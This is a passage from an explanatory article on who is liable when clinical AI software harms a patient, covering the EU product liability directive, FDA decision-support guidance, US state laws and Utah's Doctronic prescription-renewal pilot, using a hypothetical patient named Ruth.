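- Importers, online marketplaces and firms that substantially modify a product may be liable as well as the manufacturer.
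- Contracts can't exclude or limit this liability.
- Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least probable.

The Directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a company it is hearing a claim against to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not. Ruth would still have to account for the other causes of her fall. The Directive also doesn't make a practice pay for a clinician's mistake.

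EU countries have until 9 December to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. After that date, a patient's position will depend on whether their country has done so and how it worded its law. The society expects the new rules to apply in Northern Ireland from the same day, even without a new law from Westminster, because of the post-Brexit arrangements there. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a software developer that a patient in Birmingham with the same injury would not have.

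### The rules in the US

The federal government regulates medical devices, while state law governs most malpractice claims. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
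2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, the law relies on the doctor instead of requiring the FDA to examine the product first, provided she can see why the software recommends something and judge it for herself. The FDA recommends that the developer explain the method and data in plain language, and that the output show any missing or unexpected information. In Ruth's case, the output would show the GP that there was no recent kidney result.

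The test is based on what the software is designed to let a doctor do, rather than what doctors do with it. The FDA recognises that automation bias increases under time pressure, so it doesn't exempt software for time-critical decisions from review. A routine plan for Ruth doesn't count as time-critical, even if her doctor has only two minutes to read it. A product could therefore avoid FDA review because doctors are able to check its advice, even if they seldom do.

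A program that gave Ruth's doctor a list of possible causes for her swelling could meet all four criteria, but one that just told the doctor to start furosemide probably would not. The FDA says it won't enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, but only if just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption, and the guidance gives a mealtime insulin dose calculator as an example of a device. The guidance is not legally binding, and whether a product counts as a device doesn't determine who pays for an injury.

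US states are taking different approaches to clinical AI. In the Los Angeles Times, the emergency doctor Hashem Zikry describes a New York bill that likens clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence. He contrasts it with a California law that requires disclosure to patients, and with Utah, Arizona and Texas, which are trying to speed up deployment. Zikry complains that the most autonomous clinical AI is in practice the least regulated. He wants independent evidence before deployment and malpractice law adapted to harm caused by AI. He also works for Counsel Health, which would benefit from one national standard instead of 50 state standards.

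### Liability and insurance in Utah's pilots

Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for using AI to renew prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division gives similar protection to a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. But the agreement leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact. The National Law Review describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

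Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It must also protect the policy office and the licensing division against claims and losses arising from its work. If Ruth sued over a renewal, the company would be the obvious defendant. The named doctor's position is less clear, because the promise not to take licensing action doesn't bind a court that hears a negligence claim.

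Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Its agreement with Utah requires the company to have enough financial resources to use the technology responsibly but has no clause on insurance. Patients therefore depend on the limits and exclusions that Doctronic negotiated with its insurer. Utah makes a separate agreement with each company, so these terms do not automatically apply to Legion Health or the other participants.

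Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the log available for review. It must also report complaints, and any harm it learns of, to the state. But the agreement exempts the software from the usual telehealth duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Ruth might have to sue to see the log that explains her renewal.

Doctors' organisations object less to these terms than to the planned loss of human review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the state's medical board to press for physician oversight. Requiring a doctor's approval would give patients an additional check and a more familiar kind of defendant if they sued. It could also leave the doctor liable for the system's mistakes, with little power to prevent them, if the company controlled the questions and the time allowed for each review.

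Courts had not settled who is liable in such cases by June 2026, mostly because nobody had brought the question before them, Michelle Mello told Marketplace. She saw little sign that many claims were coming. The lack of claims is weak evidence of safety, since patients may not know that software contributed to an injury. The Medical Protection Society expects it will take years for the number and type of claims to become clear, and both cases in its paper are hypothetical.
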